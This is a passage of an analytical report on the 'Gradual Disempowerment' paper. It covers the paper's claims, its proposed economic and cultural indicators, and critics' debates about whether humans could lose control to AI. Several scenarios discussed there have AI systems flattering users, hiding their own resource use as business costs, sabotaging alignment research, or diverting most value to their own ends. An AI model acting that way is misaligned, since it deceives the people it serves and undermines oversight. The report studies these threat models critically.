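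*Gradual Disempowerment* also distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment in culture. It compares the future of human culture to the current situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. A boom in human music and literature would therefore be compatible with relative disempowerment, and a decline with absolute disempowerment, in which people no longer benefit from the culture around them.

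Discounting growth is fair because people can be comfortable without having influence. A theory may also reasonably predict that a familiar measure will stop working, as Christiano did for official statistics in 2019. But proponents who discount growth as evidence against the theory can't fairly cite a recession as evidence for it, unless they explain in advance why a recession would show a loss of influence. They also need other measures that would be different if people kept control. The paper proposes some metrics in its later pages.

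Another obstacle is that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate. *Gradual Disempowerment* says this is because people have never seen the alternative, as no large society has ever run without human labour. This is a fair explanation of why the danger could go unnoticed, but it is equally a reason for modesty about the forecast. The authors have to rely on partial cases such as oil states, and the whole argument becomes weaker if those cases turn out to be poor guides.

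### The ICML version

In January 2025 the paper was titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, with a subtitle about systemic existential risks from incremental AI development. By July the title had become *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. "Position" marks it as an argument for a point of view, which ICML publishes separately from ordinary research results. The new title states only that a risk exists, which could be true whether the probability is 2 per cent or 80 per cent, although it sounds more certain than the old one.

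Kulveit and colleagues changed little in the body of the abstract and kept hedges such as "can weaken" and "could lead to". Neither the abstract nor the lay summary gives a date or a probability.

The lay summary answers two alternative views. One is that new technology has usually made people better off. The authors reply that this happened because economies, states and cultures needed people to take part. Historians can check that reply, because it implies that ordinary people should have gained less where rulers did not need their work. The other view is that people would notice what was happening and organise to stop it. The authors answer "Not necessarily", which allows that people might stop it.

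*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, without hedging, that companies that profit from replacing people "will also push" to influence governments and public opinion in favour of doing so. This is its reason for the second answer, and it is more informative than the answer itself. Researchers could check lobbying records and campaign donations to see whether the companies that gain most from automation spend increasing amounts on opposing limits to it. Such spending would confirm only that companies try to exert influence. The argument also requires them to succeed more often than the people who organise against them, and the summary gives no estimate of this.

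The lay summary also contains a claim about the present, that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. One such plan would refute it, but critics and proponents would first have to agree on what makes a plan plausible, and people who doubt the danger will more readily accept a plan for averting it.

### Evidence against the six claims

The paper makes six core claims but does not list observations that would refute them. The observations in the table are this report's, derived from the wording of the claims.

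| Core claim | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to | In most countries, what these systems deliver bears little relation to what people want, so there is little alignment to lose |
| 2. People's deliberate acts and the systems' need for people keep the systems aligned | Groups without a vote kept their rights and services just as well after their labour lost its value |
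| 3. As the systems need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken | Several democracies come to live mainly on taxes from AI profits, and twenty years later their policies follow voters' wishes as closely as before |
| 4. AI will follow existing harmful incentives more effectively | Media companies that AI largely runs mislead their audiences no more than human-run rivals with the same business model |
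| 5. Misalignment in one system makes it worse in the others | Whenever automation cuts wages, governments respond with redistribution and stricter limits on corporate influence |
| 6. Growing misalignment across the systems would probably end in people's disempowerment, which would be an existential catastrophe | People who have lost most of their influence over all three systems regain it through elections or protest while AI still does most of the work |

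Some of the claims matter more to the argument than others. The fourth adds a further danger to the first three, so the conclusion does not depend on it. If the second or third failed, there would be little reason to expect that replacing workers would take away people's influence. If the fifth failed, people would have a good chance of using politics to reverse their economic losses.

Some evidence on the second claim already exists. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments give them pensions and healthcare, which shows that a group can be treated well without supplying labour. But retired people vote in large numbers and workers expect to grow old themselves, which weakens this evidence against implicit alignment. A study of groups that lost their economic value and had no vote would be much more informative, so the table specifies such groups.

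Any test of the third claim has to specify who counts as "people". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that those who owned shares and land would still have an income if wages disappeared. Governments might then continue to follow owners' wishes and ignore everyone else. A researcher who averaged the two groups could conclude that citizens had kept their influence when most of them had lost it. To avoid this error, researchers would have to survey people who own little and compare their preferences with government policy.

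Historians and political scientists could test the first two claims now. Testing the next three requires at least one industry or country in which AI has replaced a large share of human work. The last can be tested only after people have lost most of their influence, when a negative result would come too late to help them. Even then, one country's recovery might not refute the claim, because Kulveit and colleagues have in mind a loss that is "global and permanent", and the country might have recovered only because its neighbours had kept their influence and could support it.

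## The indicators the paper names

Kulveit and colleagues name eleven quantities to track in the economy, culture and politics so that governments and researchers can detect gradual disempowerment and respond to it. They admit that researchers have no outside reference point for judging how well a whole economy or culture serves people. Other researchers have since proposed their own indicators, including a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

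The paper sets no threshold for any of the eleven indicators and gives a current value only for the labour share. It also doesn't state which way each indicator would move, so the directions in the table follow from its wider argument.

| Indicator | What it would measure | Data today | Expected direction | Level given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | | | | |
| Labour share of GDP | Income that people receive for work | Official US series, quarterly since 1947 | Down, toward zero | About 60% now; no threshold |
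| AI share of GDP | Output due to AI, separate from labour and capital | No official series | Up | None |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Who controls firms | No series | Up | None |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Money that AI systems spend without a person's approval | No series | Up | None |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Where wealth accumulates | Company accounts, but no agreed way to sort the industries | Toward AI-heavy industries | None |
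| **Culture** | | | | |
| Human share of widely consumed content | Who makes what people read, watch and hear | Partial: samples of web pages | Down | None |
| Human–AI relationships | How many people have them, and how deep they go | Occasional surveys | Up | None |
| Cultural transmission | How ideas and habits spread | No agreed measure | More of it through AI | None |
| **Politics** | | | | |
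| Complexity of legislation | Whether people can understand the law | Public legal texts, but no standard measure | Up | None |
| AI's role in law, policy and security | How far the state runs on AI | Patchy, especially for security | Up | None |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Whether voting and protest change outcomes | Academic studies comparing policy with opinion | Down | None |

The authors also want researchers to test how well AI systems can sway people's emotions, write persuasively and invent ideologies. High scores would show that AI could gain influence over culture, but not that it had done so. For the links between systems, they want early warnings of harmful feedback loops and studies of AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation. They don't describe what a harmful loop would look like in the data.

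Several of the eleven indicators would be hard to measure even with full access to the facts. One is AI's share of GDP, which national accounts have no category for because the income goes to whoever owns the AI. Suppose a firm pays two clerks a combined $80,000 a year and replaces them with software that costs $5,000. Counting the revenue of AI companies would give $5,000, while counting the value of the work might give $80,000. If competition keeps AI cheap, its share measured by revenue could stay small even when AI does most of the work.

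Corporate decisions raise a similar problem. A manager who approves every AI recommendation within seconds still appears in the company's records as the person who decided. A more informative measure would be how often managers reject a recommendation, and whether the firm then does what they want.

Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. But legislatures were passing long and obscure laws well before AI, and citizens can now ask a chatbot to explain them. The indicator could therefore rise while people's understanding improves.

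Official statistics cover the labour share, and researchers have good estimates of how much web text AI has written or edited. Consumer spending, which the paper uses elsewhere, and employment in jobs that AI could do are not on the list but are also relevant to the argument.

### The labour share

Kulveit and colleagues write that the US labour share has been "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century", a figure they take from the Penn World Table, an international database. The economist Nicholas Kaldor included this stability in his 1961 list of broad facts about growth.

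The latest official figure for the labour share is a preliminary 53.0 per cent, for the third quarter of 2026. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes it as the lowest since the series began in 1947. BLS covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP, and leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households, so its figure doesn't show that the share has fallen by seven points since the paper appeared.

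The BLS series has to be compared with its own earlier values. The share was about 65 per cent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives a figure of 63.9 per cent for early 2000. The share has therefore fallen by about eleven points since 2000.

Much of this decline came too early for generative AI to have caused it. Jayakumar (2026), in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*, quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that in 2022 labour's share of US income was already at its lowest since the Great Depression. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year. GDN Online, a news site, attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation.

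The decline also casts doubt on the paper's baseline. If American workers kept their political and economic influence while their share fell by eleven points, a moderate fall is a poor sign of disempowerment. Someone who thinks they lost influence after 2000 would draw the opposite conclusion, but would have to explain how they lost it without AI.

The share has fallen faster recently, though one year is too little to establish a new trend. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives the share as an index, which fell by 1.6 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is a drop of about 0.9 percentage points in the share itself, roughly twice the average yearly fall since 2000. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the productivity growth that has accompanied the decline partly to AI adoption.

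So far, the income workers have lost has gone to other people, since shareholders receive the profits. A falling labour share can therefore shift influence from workers to owners without giving any to AI. This gives the authors good reason to want a separate figure for AI's share, though nobody has settled how to calculate it.

Anyone who bets on the labour share has to specify the measure. According to the socialist news site WSWS (2026), Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal* calculated that labour received 51 per cent of gross domestic income in the first quarter of 2026. BLS's first estimate of the labour share for the same quarter was 54.1 per cent.

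The figure's publication date matters too. BLS first reported a labour share of 52.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, a record low at the time. It then reported 53.0 per cent for the third quarter and called that a record low as well. Both statements were correct when made, because an annual revision in between had raised the second-quarter figure to about 53.4 per cent, going by the index. A forecast that the second-quarter share would be below 53 per cent would have looked right before the revision and wrong after it.

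### Consumer spending

Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP and call it "fairly stable". They use this share to show that human wants drive most demand in the economy. They would expect the share to fall if AI took over, as businesses turned to serving AI.

The official share was 67.9 per cent in 2024, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025). YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), which uses the same government source, puts it at 68.2 per cent in September 2025. It has stayed between 66 and 69 per cent since 2000, so "fairly stable" is a reasonable description of this century.

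The longer record shows that the level of consumer spending as a share of GDP is a poor measure of human influence over the economy. The share was 58.9 per cent in 1967, nine points lower than in 2024, although machines were not running the American economy then. It fell from 69.3 per cent in 1940 to 48.4 per cent in 1944, when the country was at war, and was back at 63.4 per cent by 1946. A boom in data-centre construction could also lower the share for a few years even while every household bought more.

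The two economic series have also moved in opposite directions. Between 2000 and 2025 the BLS labour share fell by about ten points, while consumer spending rose from 66 to about 68 per cent of GDP. Besides wages, households can spend dividends, pensions and benefits, and they can borrow or save less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a declining labour share reduces what households can afford to consume, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. The figures are only modest evidence against this claim, because ten points is a small fall compared with the near-total loss of wages they have in mind. They still show that consumer spending can hold its share of GDP for decades while the labour share falls.

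These figures also don't show who chose the purchases. If an AI assistant picks a family's groceries, insurance and holidays, statisticians count the spending just as they would if the family had picked them. The authors themselves suggest that AI could increasingly recommend what consumers buy.

### Employment in exposed jobs

Statistics for the whole economy can't show whether AI caused a change, so researchers compare jobs whose tasks AI could do with jobs it could hardly affect. In the best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from the company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

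The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 0.89/1.10, or 81 per cent, of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three, which is the study's headline gap of 19 per cent. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

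The gap widened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, and the number who left changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mainly use it to complement their own work.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. They promise monthly updates on a public dashboard, which forecasters can use to score their predictions.

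Other American evidence is less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to study unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. It did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a sales assistant adds to the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured without adding to unemployment.

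The European results are also mixed:

- In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 per cent since the third quarter of 2022. Total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8 per cent, while it fell by 6.4 per cent in the least exposed, as Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reported.
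- In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Bertheau (2026), in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, add that fewer contracts are ending too, and that firms using AI intensively employ about as many people as they would be expected to from the record of other firms.
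- In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) includes this result in its review of the evidence.
- Across the European Union, the agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on the young. Infobae reports that the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent for young people between 2022 and 2025, and from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent for those aged 30 to 49. In proportion, the older group's rate fell slightly more.

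Together, these studies make it plausible that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but they show little sign of a wider loss of work. The reduced hiring would fit what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task invest less in learning to do it, making the takeover more likely. A firm that stops training junior accountants today may have no senior accountants to compare with the software in fifteen years.

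The step would also fit a milder explanation equally well, in which firms eventually run short of experienced staff and compete for beginners again. If young people's pay and hiring in exposed occupations recover as experienced workers retire, the self-reinforcing cycle has not taken hold there.

### AI-written content

The best recent estimate of AI's share of written culture comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public archive. They ran two automatic AI-text detectors on the pages and corrected for errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when very little AI text existed.

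By one estimate, about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the share to rise.

The paper's indicator, however, concerns widely consumed content. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how central they are in the web's network of links. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages on the most central sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least central, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. The figure was about 6 per cent for university and government sites and 29.5 per cent for commercial sites with .com addresses.

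The ranking is also a rough guide to readership, because it reflects how much time someone would spend on each site if they followed links at random. Over the whole period, the most central sites held about 4 per cent of the pages but would have received about 30 per cent of that person's time. The AI share of what people read on the web is therefore probably below 24 per cent. Real readers use search engines and social media, though, and the study doesn't cover video or music.

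News articles provide another partial measure. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9 per cent, mostly at small local papers. They also cite the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. AI's share of all pages can keep rising after its share of new pages stops rising, because new pages gradually outnumber the old ones. If Graphite's result holds up, AI's share of all pages would eventually level off too, with people still writing part of the web.

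The study also offers a first look at cultural transmission. AI companies train new models on web text, including text that earlier models wrote. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to increasingly influence the style and conventions of later ones. They measured only the amount of AI text, so the size of this influence remains unknown.

### What the authors leave open

Kulveit and colleagues list three measurement problems for future research: how to distinguish helpful augmentation of people's abilities from harmful displacement of their influence, how to identify the tipping points beyond which human influence is "critically compromised", and how to tell whether a remedy works.

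The web study shows why the first question matters. Its 24 per cent figure doesn't distinguish pages that AI wrote alone from pages whose authors kept full control, like the novelist who uses AI only to check her grammar. Someone who used AI to write in a foreign language may even have gained influence.

Labour economists have a partial answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate automation from complementary use with data from Anthropic, which classifies what people ask its Claude models to do. This works for tasks, but complementary use can reduce a person's influence more than automation does. A shopkeeper who automates her bookkeeping keeps full control of her shop, whereas a legislator who uses AI to complement his work may come to adopt whatever it drafts. Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger, imagining politicians who formally decide but depend on AI for advice on what to pass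 and even on what the law is.

A better test would be whether the outcome still changes when people want something different. Researchers could record what legislators want beforehand, give their AI assistants the same brief, and see how closely the final law follows the legislators' wishes when these conflict with the first draft. This would measure influence directly, unlike employment figures or counts of AI text.

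The third question is difficult because governments choose their own policies. If a country taxes AI profits and its labour share stops falling, the tax may have worked, or strong unions may have both won the tax and protected wages. To tell which, researchers would need similar countries without the tax, or a government willing to introduce it in some regions before others.

### When a falling share becomes a prediction

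The labour share has the best data of the indicators, and "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that it will fall. But weaker unions and globalisation could also lower it, so another record low next year would do little to show whether AI was the cause.

An arbitrary threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The invented example given earlier predicted a share below 50 per cent by the end of 2035. In the BLS series, the share has fallen by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year since early 2000, and at that pace it would reach about 49 per cent by the deadline. The prediction would come true if the old trend continued, so its success would be very weak evidence that AI was displacing people.

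A threshold of 45 per cent would be more demanding. To reach it in time, the share would have to fall every year by almost 0.9 points, as much as it fell in the latest year. Someone who blames the long decline on unions and trade would expect the share to stay well above 45 per cent. A result near 45 per cent would favour an explanation that involves AI, especially if the share fell most steeply in the industries that had automated most. A result near 50 per cent would count against such an explanation, provided that firms had handed a large share of their work to AI by then. Nobody has proposed these numbers, and a proponent might have good reasons to choose others.

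To score a forecast, the two sides need only a threshold that one of them considers likely to be reached and the other doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues could choose one now, without first finding a tipping point, which may take decades of research.

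## The first critics and the questions they raised, 2025

Replies to the 2025 paper began the day it was announced. Most critics accepted that AI would take over much human work but doubted that people would lose influence as a result. They argued in blog posts and comment threads, often in rough form, and seldom said what would change their minds. Their disagreements still point to several cruxes.

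### Collusion and control

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans had ever been in control. A single person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, he argued, but societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals, because people don't collude enough. Cowen expected that AI systems wouldn't either. Chinese and American systems were unlikely to act together, and developers were already copying the Chinese company DeepSeek's model cheaply, so he foresaw many AIs with many human owners. He thought "checks and balances forever" was the likelier outcome.

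"Forever" makes this a bold forecast, but Cowen didn't say how anyone would recognise that checks and balances had failed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), replied that the paper never uses the word "collusion". In its scenario, the AIs compete with one another, while people would have to collude to stop each other from handing over decisions. He pointed out that rivalry among humans has not helped monkeys. Both men therefore expect AIs not to unite against people, so finding that they don't would not support one man's view over the other's.

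Mowshowitz and Cowen disagree about whether owners will control their AIs. Mowshowitz proposed adding a seventh claim to the paper's six, that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because it is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't. Cowen assumes that human ownership will keep power spread among people. Evidence that owners regularly overrule their AI systems and stay in business would favour Cowen's view.

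### All people or most people

Tom Davidson, a co-founder of the research group Forethought, wrote the most detailed early critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose their wages and much of their political influence once states no longer need their work. But he expects a small number of capital owners, executives and officials to keep their power. He sees this as an extreme concentration of power among humans, and thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* gives little reason to expect the people at the top to lose control too.

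Davidson and "Gradual Disempowerment" predict much the same thing for ordinary citizens. A collapsing labour share and a government that ignores voters would fit both views. Only what happens to the most powerful people would distinguish them, and that evidence would arrive late.

Davidson guesses that, if the technical problem of alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives no probability for those other outcomes, so the estimate depends on the reader's own. A combined probability of 40 per cent for them would imply 4 per cent for disempowerment, while 5 per cent would imply 0.5 per cent. He also gives no dates for any of these outcomes.

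The guess also depends on what "solved" means. Jan Kulveit, replying under Davidson's post, took an aligned AI to be one that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He thought people could still be disempowered with such AI, even without extreme power concentration. He agreed that the danger would depend on misalignment or power concentration if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Davidson answered that even under the weaker standard he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so their disagreement is not only about definitions.

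Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, he says, and an aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could get themselves. If he is right, some of the paper's indicators are nearly useless as they stand. AI's share of major corporate decisions, for example, would rise both in a future he welcomes and in the one the paper warns about.

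### Ownership of capital

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people lose economic power when they stop earning wages. Davidson replies that income would then flow to the owners of capital, who are human. He sees no reason why competition would push AIs to own anything, because an investor could stay competitive by telling her AIs to make her as much money as possible and never checking on them.

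If AIs did earn wages, Davidson expects competition to drive those wages down. Suppose an AI accountant costs $1 an hour to run and charges $10. Anyone can run another copy and charge $9, and the price keeps dropping until it barely covers the cost of computing, leaving the AI nothing to save. If AI wages stayed high, Davidson says, governments could easily tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people, though he doesn't predict that they will.

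A commenter objected that the same reasoning would show that companies can never grow. Some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages, and some AIs might too. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall to cost, but thought they might come close. He was more impressed by the suggestion that AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and business spending. An AI-run firm might record computing that served only the AI's ends as a cost of production. The firm would pay no tax on that computing, and its accounts would still list its human owners as owning everything.

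On the EA Forum, where the authors had also posted the paper, Matthew Barnett made a similar case for ownership. He said that retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and state support, and he thought everyone could do so if the law protected their property. Ian Turner replied that this works only if people earn as high a return on their capital as AIs do, because otherwise the AIs would eventually own nearly all the capital.

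How long "eventually" takes depends on the gap between the two rates of return. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all capital and earn 5 per cent a year, while AIs start with 1 per cent, and everyone reinvests everything. If the AIs earn 10 per cent a year, they overtake people after about 99 years. If they earn 30 per cent, they do so after about 21 years. Davidson would reply that AIs can invest on people's behalf, which should close the gap. Turner's argument therefore holds only if AIs invest better for themselves than for their clients.

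Barnett also questioned whether a loss of relative power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, yet its members didn't necessarily become poorer, and most other people gained. He added that AIs might deserve moral consideration. Someone who shares this view could accept every factual prediction in the paper and still deny that the result is a catastrophe, and no indicator could settle that dispute.

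### The security of property

Kulveit's main answer on capital was that owners depend on the state to enforce their rights. People in Britain and America think of property as very secure, but in his view they would rely more on the state once it also had to collect and distribute the income that wages used to provide. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Centuries ago the monarch had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money. Officials still collect in the king's name, but he now has almost no say. People could similarly become nominal recipients of AI income.

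Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does today, when everyone already relies on it. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, because wages protect people when the state fails, and a society without wages loses that protection even if its property laws stay the same.

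Davidson had proposed a partial remedy in his notes. The state would distribute money from AI taxes, require everyone to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would have an income that didn't depend on a new vote for redistribution each year. They would still need courts to protect that income, and access to good investments. The commenter who answered for Kulveit pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter replied that such rules would restrict AIs at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans who were allowed to invest.

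Turner doubted that law could bind AIs much more capable than people, since chimpanzees and dolphins could never have used law to keep humans out of their habitats. Barnett compared humanity to an individual, whom the law protects even though the rest of society is far stronger. The comparisons differ because an individual citizen belongs to the group that writes and enforces the laws. How well the law protected people would therefore depend on whether they still helped enforce it.

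Secure property might not be enough to protect owners. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, one of the paper's authors imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have index funds and honest human representatives. Nobody steals from them, but companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it until the monkeys have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. If this is a fair picture, the rising cost of necessities that the paper warns of could ruin owners as well as workers.

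### Supply and demand in culture

Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch. He expects people to keep steering culture because they will have the money and choose what to consume. AI could exploit people's weaknesses, but he thinks those who fall for it would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy people who were flourishing. He offers this as a reason for doubt rather than a refutation.

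Kulveit replied that culture shapes what consumers want. He said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter, which in turn influences Elon Musk's views, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running the accounts. Davidson answered that Musk remains exceptionally productive and would lose influence if he were constantly on his phone. He added that people would own the AIs that make culture. The reply on Kulveit's behalf was that people already produce clickbait for money, and that companies with human shareholders would compete to make more of it.

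A commenter on Davidson's post gave the critics a better argument. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce, so groups that favour human control might pay for only 1 per cent of AI content and still make it about as engaging as the other 99 per cent. Readers could then choose the side they preferred. The argument holds only if spending more on content soon stops making it more appealing.

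Spending figures don't show whether AI has shaped what people want. It would therefore help to know whether heavy users of manipulative AI products lose income and status, as Davidson expects, and whether other people then avoid those products.

### Partly aligned AI

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI is somewhat misaligned for a long time. Badly misaligned AI may seize power, which is the older worry, and he thinks the argument fails if AI is very well aligned. He doubts that AI would stay somewhat misaligned for years.

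His reason is that people would put millions of superintelligent AIs (systems far more capable than any human) to work on alignment. Each would think more than a hundred times faster than a person, so a million of them would do over 100 million years' worth of human thinking in a year. If they were aligned enough to make some progress, they could use it to improve their successors, which would make more progress still. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which is again a case of AI seeking power. Or they might have no motive to help, but he thinks people would probably notice that.

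He allows that the middle condition could persist, since alignment might become harder as AIs grow more capable and their work more complex, and all that research might not keep up. One of the paper's authors added in the replies that safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI, so that companies under competitive pressure don't use a solution even when they have one. In that case a breakthrough in alignment research would do little to settle the crux. One would have to see whether the systems that companies actually deploy become more faithful to their users over several years.

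### Competition against self-interest

Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up disempowered. There are few of them, and they would want and could get truthful AI advisers, who would warn them. He thinks they would probably face an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but may suffer for it in later rounds.

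A small example shows what this argument requires. Suppose two leaders repeatedly choose between restraint and racing ahead with AI. Each gets 3 per round if both show restraint and 1 if both race, and a leader who races alone gets 5. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a leader values the next round compared with the current one. If one betrayal leads to racing ever after, restraint pays when:

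3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

This holds if *d* is at least 0.5, so reasonably patient leaders can cooperate. But if a single betrayal wins a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later round, the right-hand side becomes 5 / (1 − *d*), and leaders do better by betraying, however patient they are. Davidson's optimism therefore depends on nobody being able to win the race in one move.

The authors gave several reasons why leaders might fail to cooperate. One of them, replying to Davidson, suggested that a leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power and let AI take over his domain afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do it.

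Kulveit questioned whether the people at the top are in charge. He thought presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. If a government's AIs were loyal to the state, officials would end up approving whatever the AIs proposed. If the AIs were loyal to the president, the country would become a personal dictatorship, which he expected citizens and officials to resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AIs' goals.

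Kulveit again used the example of the British monarchy, where officials do many things in the king's name that he doesn't decide. A commenter objected that kings lost their power through violence. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. The commenter thought this looked more like a takeover than a gradual loss, but conceded that later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully. The monarchy is therefore a weak precedent for an unforced loss of power.

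Under Mowshowitz's post, one of the authors said his crux was whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve "as everyone gets smarter together". He imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or find more sophisticated ways to threaten one another. He said he wasn't certain that loyal AI representatives would fail, which makes this one of the clearest admissions in the threads of what could change an author's mind. Researchers could begin to test a small version of the question by comparing how often more and less capable AI systems negotiate agreements that benefit everyone.

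### Davidson's case for the other side

Critics also complained that the paper was too abstract. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the LessWrong thread that it needed more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Davidson wanted examples of strong incentives to do things that harm people, such as stopping food production. He then tried to build the most convincing scenario he could.

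The scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt AI models for customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they are partly misaligned, and whoever uses them gains an advantage. People come to believe whatever justifies what they are already doing. They decide that it is acceptable for an AI to spend some resources on its own preferences, or that events twenty years away don't matter. Some adopt successionism, the view that it would be good for AI to take humanity's place.

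Sellers make their AIs more flattering and addictive. Developers do less research into how customers lose out, and gradually stop offering AI that is truthful about topics that embarrass them. People who object use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that provide a tiny benefit and divert more than 99 per cent of the value to their own ends.

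There are hundreds of leaders, and none expects to die from this, so they don't stop it. Countries also can't trust each other's AIs. A country's own AI could verify a foreign AI's promises only by inspecting its training data and code, and the other country refuses to allow this because it fears giving away secrets.

Davidson judged this scenario coherent but doubted that culture would change so much. He argued that radical change often comes when an older generation dies, and he expected people to live much longer. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, and that the arrival of vast numbers of AIs would change culture the way mass immigration does.

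He also considered a version in which companies know how to align AI but choose not to sell truthful systems, because customers prefer flattery. He found it more convincing than he had expected, but still not a major threat. People can check many of an AI's statements, so the AI would have to be truthful about those, and that honesty might carry over to the rest. Employees would also want truthful AI for their own use.

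His scenario contains more steps that outsiders could observe than the paper's general account does. Researchers could check, for example, whether developers withdraw truthful answers on particular subjects or whether companies cut research into harm to their users. If developers competed to sell more truthful AI and customers paid for it, an important part of the scenario would be wrong.

### Noticing in time

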